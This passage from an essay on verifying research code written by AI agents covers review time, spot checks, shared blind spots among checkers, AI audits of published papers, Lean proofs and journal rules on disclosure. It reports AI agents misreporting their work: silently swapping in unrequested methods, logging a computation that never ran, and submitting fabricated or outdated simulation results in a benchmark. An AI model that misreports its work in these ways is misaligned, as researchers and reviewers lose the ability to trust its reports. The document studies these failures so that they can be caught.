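Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied how quickly programmers reviewed their own programs and how many defects they found. A rate of 200 lines an hour or slower worked well, and at that rate reviewers caught more than half of the defects in their code. The time needed is then

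hours = lines of code / 200

The table applies this rate to three programs and adds a quick skim for comparison. The hospital figure assumes the student's few hundred lines come to 400. CLAX-PT is the galaxy-clustering code, and Bun is a program for running JavaScript. One engineer supervised the Bun port, a rewrite of an existing program.

| Program | Lines | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Hours at 1,000 lines an hour |
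|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital analysis | 400 | 2 | 0.4 |
| CLAX-PT | 2,100 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Bun port | 535,496 | 2,677 | 535 |

Few people can read code carefully for more than about four hours a day. At that pace, the hospital analysis would take a morning to read. CLAX-PT would take a little under three days, on top of the 12 working days it took to build. The Bun port would take 669 working days, or about three years, and even skimming it would take more than six months.

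No single supervisor can read half a million lines, so a project of that size has to depend on something like Cherny's approach. That approach also suits a port, because the old program can supply the right answer for any input. The hospital analysis has no older program to match, and a person can read it in two hours, so someone should read all the code in an analysis of a few hundred lines.

These times are probably too low for agents' code, because Kemerer and Paulk's reviewers had written the programs themselves and already knew them. Even careful readers missed a large share of the defects, so reading can't replace tests.

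Code also changes after someone has read it. paulgp told the agent to commit its work at every stage, which let him review the pipeline in small pieces and, after a later request, read only what had changed. At 200 lines an hour, reading a 12-line change takes under four minutes, while rereading an 800-line program takes four hours. The reader still has to check which later steps use the changed lines.

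Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with agents, notes that once agents write the code, the delays move mainly to planning, reviewing and deploying, which still run at human speed. If a supervisor schedules the agent's 25 minutes but not the four hours of reading, nobody will have time to read the code.

### When the reader can't judge the code

More time to read a program doesn't help someone who can't follow it. In an essay published by Boston University, a biostatistician with a medical degree describes a summer internship at a pharmaceutical company, where the intern used AI to build a pipeline that finds published studies, screens them and extracts their summary statistics. The results looked good at first, but a closer check found mismatched article identifiers, missing results and wrong statistics. The model's own quality control had missed all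 of these errors.

The intern then read the code and found that the AI had replaced established methods with its own approach, based on a web search, without mentioning it. The intern knew the subject well enough to catch this, but had never studied software engineering and could not meaningfully review the parts of the pipeline that involved it. The intern's manager and colleagues were computational biologists with little background in Python development, so they spot-checked the output.

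Spot checks find common errors much more reliably than rare ones. If a fault affects 2 percent of the papers and the group checks 30 at random, it has about a 55 percent chance (0.98^30) of seeing no affected paper. If the fault affects a quarter of the papers, the same 30 checks will almost certainly include an affected one. The rarer fault might occur only in papers that report results in an unusual format, and a programmer could spot it by reading the relevant function, without seeing such a paper.

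In *Responsible use of AI in research software*, a guide published by Britain's Software Sustainability Institute, Edmunds calls this problem the "debugging cliff". Most researchers know enough English to correct and answer for text that an AI wrote, but a researcher who knows her discipline well may not know enough programming to understand the code. Edmunds adds that journal editors and reviewers may have the same difficulty. The guide also says that AI-generated code has 1.7 times more defects, but it doesn't name the analysis behind that figure, which is therefore less well supported than the guide's description of the problem.

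Harwood makes the same point about skills in *Can an AI-Coding Agent Replace an RSE?* He leads a group of research software engineers (RSEs), programmers who specialise in research code, at the University of Manchester. He argues that a reviewer needs to know software architecture, design and the finer points of the language, and that not all users of agents do. He wants RSEs to offer short reviews and tell researchers whether their code is good enough for exploration, needs strengthening or needs replacing. Harwood has an obvious interest in demand for RSEs, but the intern's project would have benefited from such a review.

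A research software engineer and a scientist can divide the work of reading the code, but the engineer can't replace the scientist. The engineer might approve a tidy function that removes every firm with an incomplete price history, while an economist would ask why those histories stop.

A supervisor also needs to know whether the people who read the code understood it. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which auditors choose a piece of work and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. AI may help find and display material, but not answer the questions. If the team doesn't understand an important part, nothing that depends on the work can be released until they do.

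Auditors could pick projects at random. If the people responsible don't understand a quarter of all projects, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of including at least one such project, since 1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99. If they don't understand 5 percent of projects, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

Nobody has piloted the scheme yet. Bodkin and colleagues designed it for the largest AI companies, and they estimate that a trial with at least 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 hours per audit. No university department could spend that long on each thesis. A much quicker version is a meeting where the student, with the agent switched off, explains lines of code that the supervisor picks.

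### What to read first

When there isn't time to read all the code, the group should start with the steps where an error could change the paper's main claim the most and no other check would catch it. Steps whose errors would be harmless or obvious can wait.

Ranking by consequences is similar to some advice for software engineers. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani sorts work with agents into six levels. At the lowest, a person decides on each suggestion, and Osmani recommends it when errors would have serious consequences, among other cases. Osmani adds that it's normal to move between levels within one task. A researcher can likewise read some functions line by line and skim others.

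paulgp's pipeline is short enough to show how the ranking works. It takes a list of share offerings compiled by Jay Ritter, matches each firm to its share prices, and computes how an investor would have done over three years compared with the market. The main claim is that these investments did 19.7 percent worse on average. paulgp had a list of things to check, and ranking the steps by the rule might give this order:

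| Order | Step | What an error could do | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute returns, including for firms that left the exchange | Change the size of the loss, or even its direction | None for the firms that left |
| 2 | Match firms to share prices | Drop firms or give them the wrong prices | Counts at each stage reveal dropped firms, but not wrong prices |
| 3 | Set the date of each offering | Shift every three-year period | Compare first-day returns with the ones Ritter published |
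| 4 | Draw the figure and table | Misreport a correct result | Compare them with the saved output |

The first lines to read are those that handle firms leaving the exchange, because many firms leave after doing badly. Suppose that 20 of 100 firms leave and lose 80 percent relative to the market, while the other 80 lose 5 percent. The average loss is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 20 percent, but it appears to be only 5 percent if the program drops the firms that left. A count of firms at that stage would show 20 missing, but it would not catch the error if the program instead kept those firms and froze each one at its last recorded price. Someone therefore has to read the code, and that person should know why firms leave.

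A second calculation may not catch an error in a step it shares with the first. paulgp had the agent add another standard measure of returns, which gave a loss of 17.8 percent. That result is reassuring about the choice of measure. But if both calculations start from the same matched firms, a bad match would affect both, so the matching code should stay where it was in the reading order.

The agent's own notes are a poor guide to what needs reading. paulgp had asked for a file recording each decision, and that file listed this second measure as already computed when no code for it existed. The person ranking the steps should therefore work from the code and its output.

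The order in which a person should read the code can change during a project. When paulgp asked for a comparison with Ritter's first-day returns, the agent said this was impossible because the pipeline used monthly prices, which can't isolate a single day. The offering dates therefore had no working check, and the code that set them should have been among the first to be read. paulgp had read that code and found the dates correct. The agent then rebuilt the analysis with daily prices, which confirmed the monthly results and made the first-day comparison possible.

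## Checks by other models, by rebuilding and by formal proof

Any second check, like paulgp's second measure of share returns, can miss an error in something it shares with the first analysis, such as the model, the code, the data file or the written instructions.

A group that wanted a second opinion on the hospital's return rate could get one in five ways, listed here roughly from the least independent to the most:

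| Second check | What it shares with the first agent's work | Would it reveal the missing patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | The model, the code and often the joined table | Perhaps, if someone asks about lost rows |
| Ask another company's model | The code and often the joined table | Perhaps |
| Have an agent rebuild the analysis from the written method | The specification and the original tables | Yes, unless it uses the same default join |
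| Have a person rebuild it | The specification and the original tables | Yes, unless she makes the same mistake |
| Prove a property of the code | The statement to be proved, if the agent wrote it | Only if someone states the right property |

### How shared blind spots add up

Suppose three checkers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.8 percent of errors get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

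Now suppose that half of each checker's misses are errors that none of the three can see. These make up 10 percent of all errors. Each checker also misses another 10 percent, which is one in nine of the remaining 90 percent. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ = 0.10 + 0.0012 = 0.101, or about 10.1 percent.

That is more than twelve times as many errors as in the first case, although each checker is exactly as good as before. Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps:

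| Number of checkers | Errors missed by all, if independent | Errors missed by all, if half the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

A much weaker checker can be more useful if it misses different errors. Someone who misses half of all errors, independently of the models, would cut the 10.1 percent to about 5 percent. In the hospital project, this could be a nurse who can't read Python but knows roughly how many patients go home each month.

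Models do differ in what they miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. The hospital paper has a similar flaw, because it never mentions that the analysis left out 120 patients.

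Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up when a group combines several checkers. If three checkers each wrongly flag 10 percent of sound results, independently of one another, 27 percent of sound results will get at least one false flag, and someone will have to look into each of those results.

### Asking the same model, or another one

Asking the same model a question again can reduce random variation in its answers, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that the model has every time, such as assuming that an unmatched patient doesn't belong in the table. The answers often differ, which can make the second look like a second opinion. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-written reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, reviewed each paper ten times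 and gave the same scores every time for only 56.5 percent of the papers.

Another company's model is somewhat more independent, but the three models in Schwartz's physics project sometimes missed the same terms. For either kind of check, the student should start a new session and provide the specification and the original tables. She should leave out the first agent's explanation and its answer of 15.9 percent, which might bias the second model toward agreeing.

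Models can be good at finding errors for an expert to confirm. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a section with a calculation he had long doubted. The results don't show how many errors the AI missed in the other papers.

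Authors increasingly run this check before anyone else sees the paper. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, 35 percent of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, said a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them.

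Gehrunger also compares searches for counterexamples in mathematics preprints from before August 2026 with searches in those from August and September. The share whose central claim needed reworking fell from 5.95 percent of 656 earlier papers to 1.46 percent of 137 later ones, which is only two papers. The share in which the searches found no counterexample rose from 36 to 61 percent.

If authors are using AI models to remove errors before they post, the literature is getting better. But a later clean result from the same or a similar model, such as a journal's AI reviewer, is then less informative, because the authors have already removed many of the errors it could find.

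### AI audits of conference papers

Several groups have used AI to check published papers in bulk. *To Err Is Human* (2025), from Stanford, counted objective errors in AI papers, such as mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures, and ignored matters of opinion such as novelty. According to Inc. Russia, James Zou and his colleagues developed the AI tool.

程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that a checker built on GPT-5 found an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one error in 99.2 percent of papers. For NeurIPS, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54 percent of the errors. About 31 percent of the NeurIPS papers had at least one error that could affect how readers interpret the results, which is a more useful figure than the 99.2 percent with any error at all.

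Some of the flags were wrong. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a Stanford presentation, reports that human experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings (83.2 percent) from what appears to be the same audit. At that rate, 4.7 flags per paper would include about 0.8 false ones. If the false flags were scattered at random, a paper with no errors would still have about a 55 percent chance of getting at least one. The presentation also warns that the share of correct flags doesn't measure how common errors are, because it doesn't count the errors the tool missed. The rise since 2021 could also partly reflect longer papers with more mathematics.

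SAI Labs, an American company that audits research, went further and tried to reproduce results. In July 2026 it had agents examine all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the supporting files and reran the experiments where possible. Ninety-two papers had at least five claims that the agents could test:

| Share of a paper's claims reproduced | Papers, out of 92 |
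|---|---|
| More than 40% | 34 |
| More than 80% | 8 |

程 goes too far in describing the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, because the agents may have reproduced up to 40 percent of the claims in each and may have caused some of the failures themselves. Other causes included missing files and software versions that no longer worked together, neither of which shows that a result is wrong. Four papers depended on models that companies had since withdrawn.

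The audit is more convincing where it points to something a person can check quickly. One paper advertised a method that trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31 percent, about eight times as many. Another paper contained a table of results from a model that was missing from its code, and no script could produce the table.

Teams can also reach different verdicts on the same paper. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23 percent. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. A journal that had commissioned only one of those teams would not have known about the disagreement.

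A disagreement shows that at least one result is wrong, but not which one. Qazinform reports that the chemist Sebastian Pios found that an AI model's predicted boiling points differed from those in a standard reference database. He first assumed the model was wrong, then read the original papers and found that the errors were in the database. The group in the hospital project would likewise have to go back to the discharge table.

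Audits can also give authors a chance to respond. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), one agent checked each of 133 figures and tables from 36 papers, and a second agent reviewed that work. People compared every regenerated plot with the published one and approved the findings before the organisers raised them publicly. The audit produced 20 open issues across ten papers, and a later audit with a newer model recommended closing 15 of them. The agents spent only 6.34 hours running commands in the first audit, so people may well have spent longer reading plots and judging findings.

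### Rebuilding from the written method

An agent that rebuilds an analysis without seeing the original code can't copy a mistake from it, but it can make a new one.

Kohler and colleagues had agents rewrite the analyses of 48 social science papers. The estimates from the three best agents had the same sign as the published ones more than 85 percent of the time, and fell within the published 95 percent confidence intervals more than 70 percent of the time. Either the agent or a gap in the written method can cause a mismatch, so a supervisor whose rebuild disagrees with the original has reason to investigate, but not yet to think the original is wrong.

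Another option is to rebuild the analysis in a different programming language. *Claude Code 24*, a blog post on checking economics code, recommends having Claude Code repeat the whole pipeline in two more languages and comparing the results digit by digit. This comparison works for calculations that always give the same answer, such as merging tables or fitting a standard regression, but not for methods that use random numbers, because each language generates different ones.

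Redoing an analysis in another language helps catch a mistake only if the two languages handle the faulty step differently. The standard `merge` command in R drops unmatched rows by default, as pandas does, so an R version of the hospital analysis could lose the same 120 patients and give an identical result. Stata's `merge` keeps unmatched rows by default and prints a count of them, so the student would see at once that 120 patients had no match.

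In *COLLIDER-BENCH*, Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026) set agents a much harder rebuild. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider search for new particles by counting collisions of particular kinds. For each of ten tasks, an agent received the published paper on one such search, along with public simulation software, and had to predict how many collisions a hypothetical particle would add to each bar of a histogram. The papers leave out details that only the experimental teams have, so the agent had to make reasonable choices of its own. Faroughy and colleagues tested six agents three times on each task, with 2.5 hours per run and no human help.

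They scored each prediction against reference values that the agent could not see:

error = √( sum of (predicted − reference)² / sum of reference² )

An error of 0 is a perfect match. Suppose the reference values for three bars are 10, 20 and 10, and an agent predicts 20, 40 and 20. The histogram has the right shape, but every bar is twice as high as it should be, and the error is 1. Agents often made this kind of mistake, which would not be visible in a plot scaled to fit the page. They selected collisions reasonably well but used the wrong production rate or failed to carry it through the calculation.

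For comparison, a physicist supervised Claude Opus 4.7 on the same tasks. Faroughy and colleagues set the pass mark at the worst error in that supervised work, 0.33, so the supervised work passed every task by definition. The strongest agents working alone passed only some of the tasks, and none reliably matched the supervised results.

Claude Opus 4.7 was also among the agents working alone, so the physicist's judgment probably explains much of the difference. But the comparison somewhat favours the physicist, because the benchmark includes only tasks that experts working with an agent had already shown to be solvable. Newer models have since been released and may do better.

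A model also read the transcripts and files from 364 runs and judged that 6 percent had fabricated results. In these runs, the agent submitted numbers that no completed simulation had produced, such as values typed into the code. Most of these runs were by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Claude Opus 4.7 had a nearly perfect record, but in one run it found and fixed a bug, ran out of time and submitted numbers from before the fix. A group that uses an agent's rebuild as a check should therefore read that agent's transcript too.

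### How well people find errors

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, report a randomised trial run by the Institute for Replication, which checks published social science. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each a published study with its code and data. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further tests.

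Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the AI-led teams, the researchers were not allowed to read the article, code or data, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
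| Known errors missed (approximate) | 78% | 82% | 93% |
| False errors reported per team (approximate) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows are rough calculations from the study's regression results. The differences in false reports could easily be due to chance, but AI-led teams seem to have reported about one real error for every false one, compared with nearly four for human-only teams.

The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so its AI-led results are weak evidence about current coding agents. The results for people are more likely to hold up. Researchers without AI found the most major errors, but in a full working day they still missed almost four-fifths of the known ones. Those with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors. They may have relied on it instead of reading the code themselves, though the trial can't establish the reason. The human-only advantage was concentrated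 among teams using Stata.

Almost every human-only team reproduced the published numbers, which shows how little a successful rerun says about errors in the code.

### A human rebuild of Claude Code's vote-by-mail paper

In 2020 the political economist Andy Hall and three colleagues published a study of universal voting by mail, where every voter receives a ballot by post. It covered counties in California, Utah and Washington. Claude Code later extended the study to the elections of 2020 to 2024 in less than an hour, and Hall released the extension on January 3, 2026. Graham Straus, a doctoral student, then rebuilt the extension by hand. Straus and Hall (2026) compare the two versions in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*

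Straus reran the original tables, worked out when each county had changed its voting system, collected the new election results and estimated the effects again. Claude had reproduced the original estimates exactly. For elections that both covered, their vote shares and turnout figures agreed almost perfectly. But Claude had left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, so its main analysis had 2,376 observations and Straus's had 2,609. The omission mattered little, because neither state changed its voting system in those years.

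Claude did worse on new analyses. It skipped a requested comparison between the earlier and later periods. In one test it left out the 2024 election, although the instructions had suggested leaving out 2020. Its paper describes another analysis as covering only the California counties that eventually adopted the new system, but the code includes other counties. Claude also kept poor records of how it had collected the data. A reader who checked only the main result would have missed these problems.

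Claude correctly dated the adoption of the new system for 29 of 30 California counties. It recorded Imperial County as having adopted the system by 2024, but the county didn't vote to do so until July 2025. Straus at first made the same mistake because the state's website was unclear, and corrected it after reading a press release. A person and a model can make the same mistake if they use the same source.

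The largest difference between the estimates came from a question of definition. Claude counted a California county as voting by mail once it had adopted a law called the Voter's Choice Act. That was correct for the original study, but in 2020 the state sent every voter a ballot, and it later made this permanent. Straus therefore calculated the effects under both definitions:

| Estimated effect | Claude Code | Straus, same definition | Straus, all California counties from 2020 |
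|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Turnout | 2.6 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |

A rebuild that used Claude's definition would have closely matched Claude's results without revealing the problem. Straus found it because he looked up what had happened in California after 2018. The second definition is also flawed. It leaves no counties without universal voting by mail to compare with after 2020, so someone who knows elections has to decide what the data can still show.

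Straus and Hall conclude that Claude did "a remarkably good job" on the main extension but needed expert oversight. Hall was not a neutral judge, since he had co-written the original study and released Claude's paper, but readers can assess Claude's work against Straus's separate data and estimates.

### What a Lean proof settles

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof by writing it and the statement it proves in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms used, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. A reader still has to confirm that the proof doesn't use Lean's `sorry` command, which marks a gap, or add an assumption as an axiom.

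The statement itself may not be the one that people care about. In the hospital project, an agent could try to prove either of these:

```
theorem nobody_added   : ∀ p, p ∈ joined → p ∈ discharged
theorem nobody_dropped : ∀ p, p ∈ discharged → p ∈ joined
```

The first means that every patient in the joined table is also in the discharge table, which is true even of the faulty table with 880 patients. The second means that every discharged patient is in the joined table. That is false for the faulty table, so Lean would not accept a proof of it. If the agent proved the first and reported that it had formally verified the join, the proof would be valid, but the joined table would still be missing patients.

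Definitions can mislead too. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean calculates 800 − 900 as 0. If a fish stock is defined as a natural number, a theorem that it never falls below zero would be true however many fish the boats took.

Proofs are also less useful outside mathematics. Someone could prove that a formula for the return rate has certain properties, but Lean can't confirm that the hospital recorded every patient or that a low return rate means good care.

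In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, Lean's kernel can check the individual steps, but a mathematician still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the theorem in the text, and judge whether the result is new or interesting. If it doesn't, she also has to check the argument herself.

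Comparing statements could take much less time than checking manuscripts in full. If a full check took a specialist 20 hours, an invented figure, all 722 manuscripts would take 14,440 hours, or about seven years of 40-hour weeks. If every manuscript had a Lean proof and comparing the statements took two hours each, also an invented figure, the total would be 1,444 hours, or about 36 weeks. Some proofs would take far longer, and even the smaller total is a lot of expert work.

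Unless somebody pays for this work, it falls to referees and to mathematicians who want to use the results. Checking costs money in economics too. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 to reproduce one study, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editing.

OpenAI decided how many manuscripts to publish and when, so it should take more responsibility for getting them checked than a volunteer referee. It could pay independent mathematicians to compare the formal statements with the written theorems, and list the results that nobody outside the company has checked. A research group that produces papers faster than its colleagues can read them has the same obligation on a smaller scale.

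## Submitting the work and correcting it afterwards

When the checks on the hospital study are finished, the supervisor uploads the manuscript and fills in the journal's forms, stating who wrote the paper, how the authors used AI, and that every author has approved the final text. Journals and conferences now agree almost completely on who is responsible for a paper, but they differ widely on whether authors have to mention that an agent wrote the code.

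### What authors promise and disclose

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, issued a position statement soon after ChatGPT appeared. COPE (2023) holds authors fully responsible for their manuscript, including any part that an AI tool produced, and bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has the same two rules. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI. In the part titled *Use of AI by Authors*, ICMJE says that authors should describe their use of AI in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper, and that nondisclosure may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

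COPE's new Code of Conduct, published in the summer of 2026, has no separate provision on AI. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explains that the tools change so quickly that specific references to AI might have been out of date by publication. The 2023 statement is therefore still the more useful guide for the supervisor.

The large machine learning conferences also make authors responsible for everything they submit. NeurIPS (2026) says this includes text, figures and references, and warns that a loosely worded request for a plot can produce invented content. ICML allows AI in writing and research if authors take full responsibility for the result. ICLR expects authors to verify and validate any research contribution a language model makes, and requires a human author even if a model produced the whole study. Under any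 of these rules, the hospital paper's authors are responsible for its wrong return rate.

The preprint server arXiv, where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, goes further and holds everyone who signs a paper individually and fully responsible for all its contents. The committee that investigated Schön declined to adopt that rule.

The rules on disclosure differ much more:

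| Rules | Do authors have to disclose an agent's work on code or analysis? |
|---|---|
| COPE | Yes, if they used AI to collect or analyse data; the methods section should name the tool and explain its use |
| ICMJE | Yes, if they used AI in producing the submitted work |
| arXiv | Yes, if the use was significant by the standards of the subject |
| ICLR, 2026 | Yes, including help with experiment code and analysis |
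| NeurIPS, 2026 | Only if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method; "basic code assistance" is exempt |
| ICML, 2026 | No, but the organisers encourage authors to explain notable uses |

In its guidance on authorship, ICMJE tells authors to report in the methods section any AI used for data collection, analysis or figures, so the guidance covers more than the manuscript itself.

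The NeurIPS exemption is hard to apply to agents. The hospital analysis uses an ordinary method, a join followed by some percentages, and the agent wrote nearly every line. The authors could reasonably regard this as basic code assistance and not disclose it. Readers would then not know that the program came from a tool that sometimes reports checks it never ran. ICLR's rule suits agents better, and the organisers have made it more precise for their next conference. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires each paper to have a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit, and gives authors a list of common research tasks showing which ones they have to disclose.

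Some publishers also have rules about what the AI may do. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* forbid using AI to invent or alter data. They allow AI to help produce a chart of results only if the chart comes directly from the data by a reproducible method that the paper reports. The hospital's bar chart would pass, because the agent's script draws it from the joined table the same way every time. A common standard may eventually replace publishers' separate rules. STM, a publishers' association, announces in *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* that it is drafting one with COPE and two international science bodies.

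None of this requires authors to say how they checked the agent's work, which would help readers most. "We used AI tools to assist with coding" could meet a disclosure rule and tell a reader almost nothing. The supervisor could write this instead:

> A coding agent (name, version, March 2026) wrote the code that joined the tables and calculated the return rates. The statistician read the join, counted the rows before and after it, and recalculated the overall rate from the hospital's original table. Nobody read the code that draws the figures.

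The last sentence may look embarrassing, but it tells a reviewer where to look.

Agents4Science, an online conference that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule on authorship by asking for an AI system as the first author of every paper. People could sign as co-authors, and AI systems also reviewed the papers. The organisers had authors rate how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing came from AI, giving readers more information about the analysis than NeurIPS requires. But if a hospital analyst wrote to the authors a year later, one of the human co-authors would still have to reply.

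### Invented references

Organisers and publishers have enforced these rules mostly in cases of fabricated references. Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, giving plausible authors and titles. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 such references in about 50 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. The conference's 2025 rules already forbade fabricated references.

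The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes the organisers' response, of which its title is a sarcastic reading. The organisers argued that even if 1.1 percent of papers had at least one wrong reference because of language models, this did not necessarily invalidate the papers' content. They suggested that an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

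They are right that a bad reference doesn't make an experiment wrong, but it does show that nobody compared that line with its source, and authors who skip one check may have skipped others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that nobody checked the AI tools' output in 100 of 1,000 papers, and that a fifth of those 100 contain an invented reference. Suppose also that 1 percent of the other 900 contain one, through a slip like the one the organisers describe. Then 20 of the 29 papers with invented references, or 69 percent, would be unchecked papers. An invented reference is therefore a good reason to examine the rest of a paper, but not proof that the rest is wrong. Looking for invented references would also miss the other 80 unchecked papers, which contain none.

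ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, was stricter. It rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted because they cited literature that did not exist. Software flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed that each one did not exist. The rule applied whether a person or a model had written the reference, so nobody had to prove that the authors had used AI.

arXiv punishes the authors as well as the paper. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, on the reasoning. If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check a model's output, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper." His examples include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as a note that a table's data are illustrative and that the author should fill in the real numbers. The penalty is a one-year ban. According to The Next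 Web, a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal.

After a ban, authors may have to show that a journal or conference has accepted their work before arXiv will take it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement depends on the reason for the ban and typically ends after three such papers. He describes the ban as a clearer way of enforcing existing policy, not a new rule. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale.

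Such penalties can fall on co-authors who did nothing wrong. Sigurðsson says that arXiv typically holds all authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed, but would ask a collaboration of thousands to find and discipline whoever posted the paper. A group of three gets no such exception, so if the hospital student pasted in an invented reference, the supervisor and the statistician could be suspended too.

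ICML says it can reject every paper submitted by anyone listed as an author on a paper that abuses peer review, for example one that consists of low-quality AI-generated content. The organisers note that this places additional responsibility on group leaders. That seems sensible, since the group leader often decides how many papers a student has to produce. But a statistician who is an author on five papers could have four good ones rejected because of a fifth whose text she barely worked on.

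All these penalties depend on traces that a reader can see. The join that dropped 120 patients left none in the text, and an author who deletes the model's leftover remarks but checks nothing else also avoids them.

### What peer reviewers can catch

Several reviewers had read each of the NeurIPS papers with invented references. Anyone can check a reference by searching for its title, whereas checking an analysis takes hours and requires the data. If reviewers missed the references, authors can't count on them to find a faulty join in the data.

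Reviewers often have access to the code. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload it, in a file of up to 100 megabytes, and ICML considers whether code is available when deciding which papers to accept. But a reviewer with four papers, each with 2,100 lines of code (the size of the CLAX-PT code), would need 42 hours to read it all at 200 lines an hour.

The reviewer can't simply give the job to her own agent either. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions or their code with any language model it hasn't approved. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, reviewers shouldn't upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors have explicitly agreed. These rules are reasonable because they protect unpublished work and, in medicine, sometimes patients, but they leave the reviewer with less help than the authors had.

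A reviewer who has only the manuscript can check whether its numbers agree with one another and whether the conclusion follows from the experiments. The graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study made that second check when they rejected the two agent-written papers. But a reviewer can't see data rows that disappeared before the first table, or the 19 comparisons that came before a reported finding. In Luo and colleagues' test, a language model that read only the papers did barely better than chance at picking out the flawed ones.

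Reviewers can still discover missing data by asking a well-chosen question. STROBE, a reporting checklist for observational studies in medicine, includes the number of people at each stage of the study. If the hospital paper had followed it, it would have listed 1,000 patients discharged and 880 analysed, and a reviewer could have asked about the other 120. Reviewers can request these counts for any study that filters or joins data.

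### Chang's five retractions

The cases above concern references, not analysis code. Retractions caused by agents' code would be hard to count even if they were common, because a notice can truthfully give "coding error" as the reason without naming who or what wrote the code. The best-known retractions for faulty code are two decades old and involved a program written by people.

Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute in California, worked out the shapes of proteins that carry drugs and other molecules through cell membranes. He did this by X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and calculate its structure from the pattern of spots. A protein has a handedness, like a glove, and its mirror image gives nearly the same pattern. To tell the two apart, crystallographers can use small differences between paired spots:

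difference = F(+) − F(−)

A program from Chang's laboratory, outside the standard software packages, swapped the two members of each pair. This reversed the sign of every difference, so the calculated structure had the wrong handedness. The program ran normally, and the structures looked plausible enough for leading journals to publish them from 2001 onwards.

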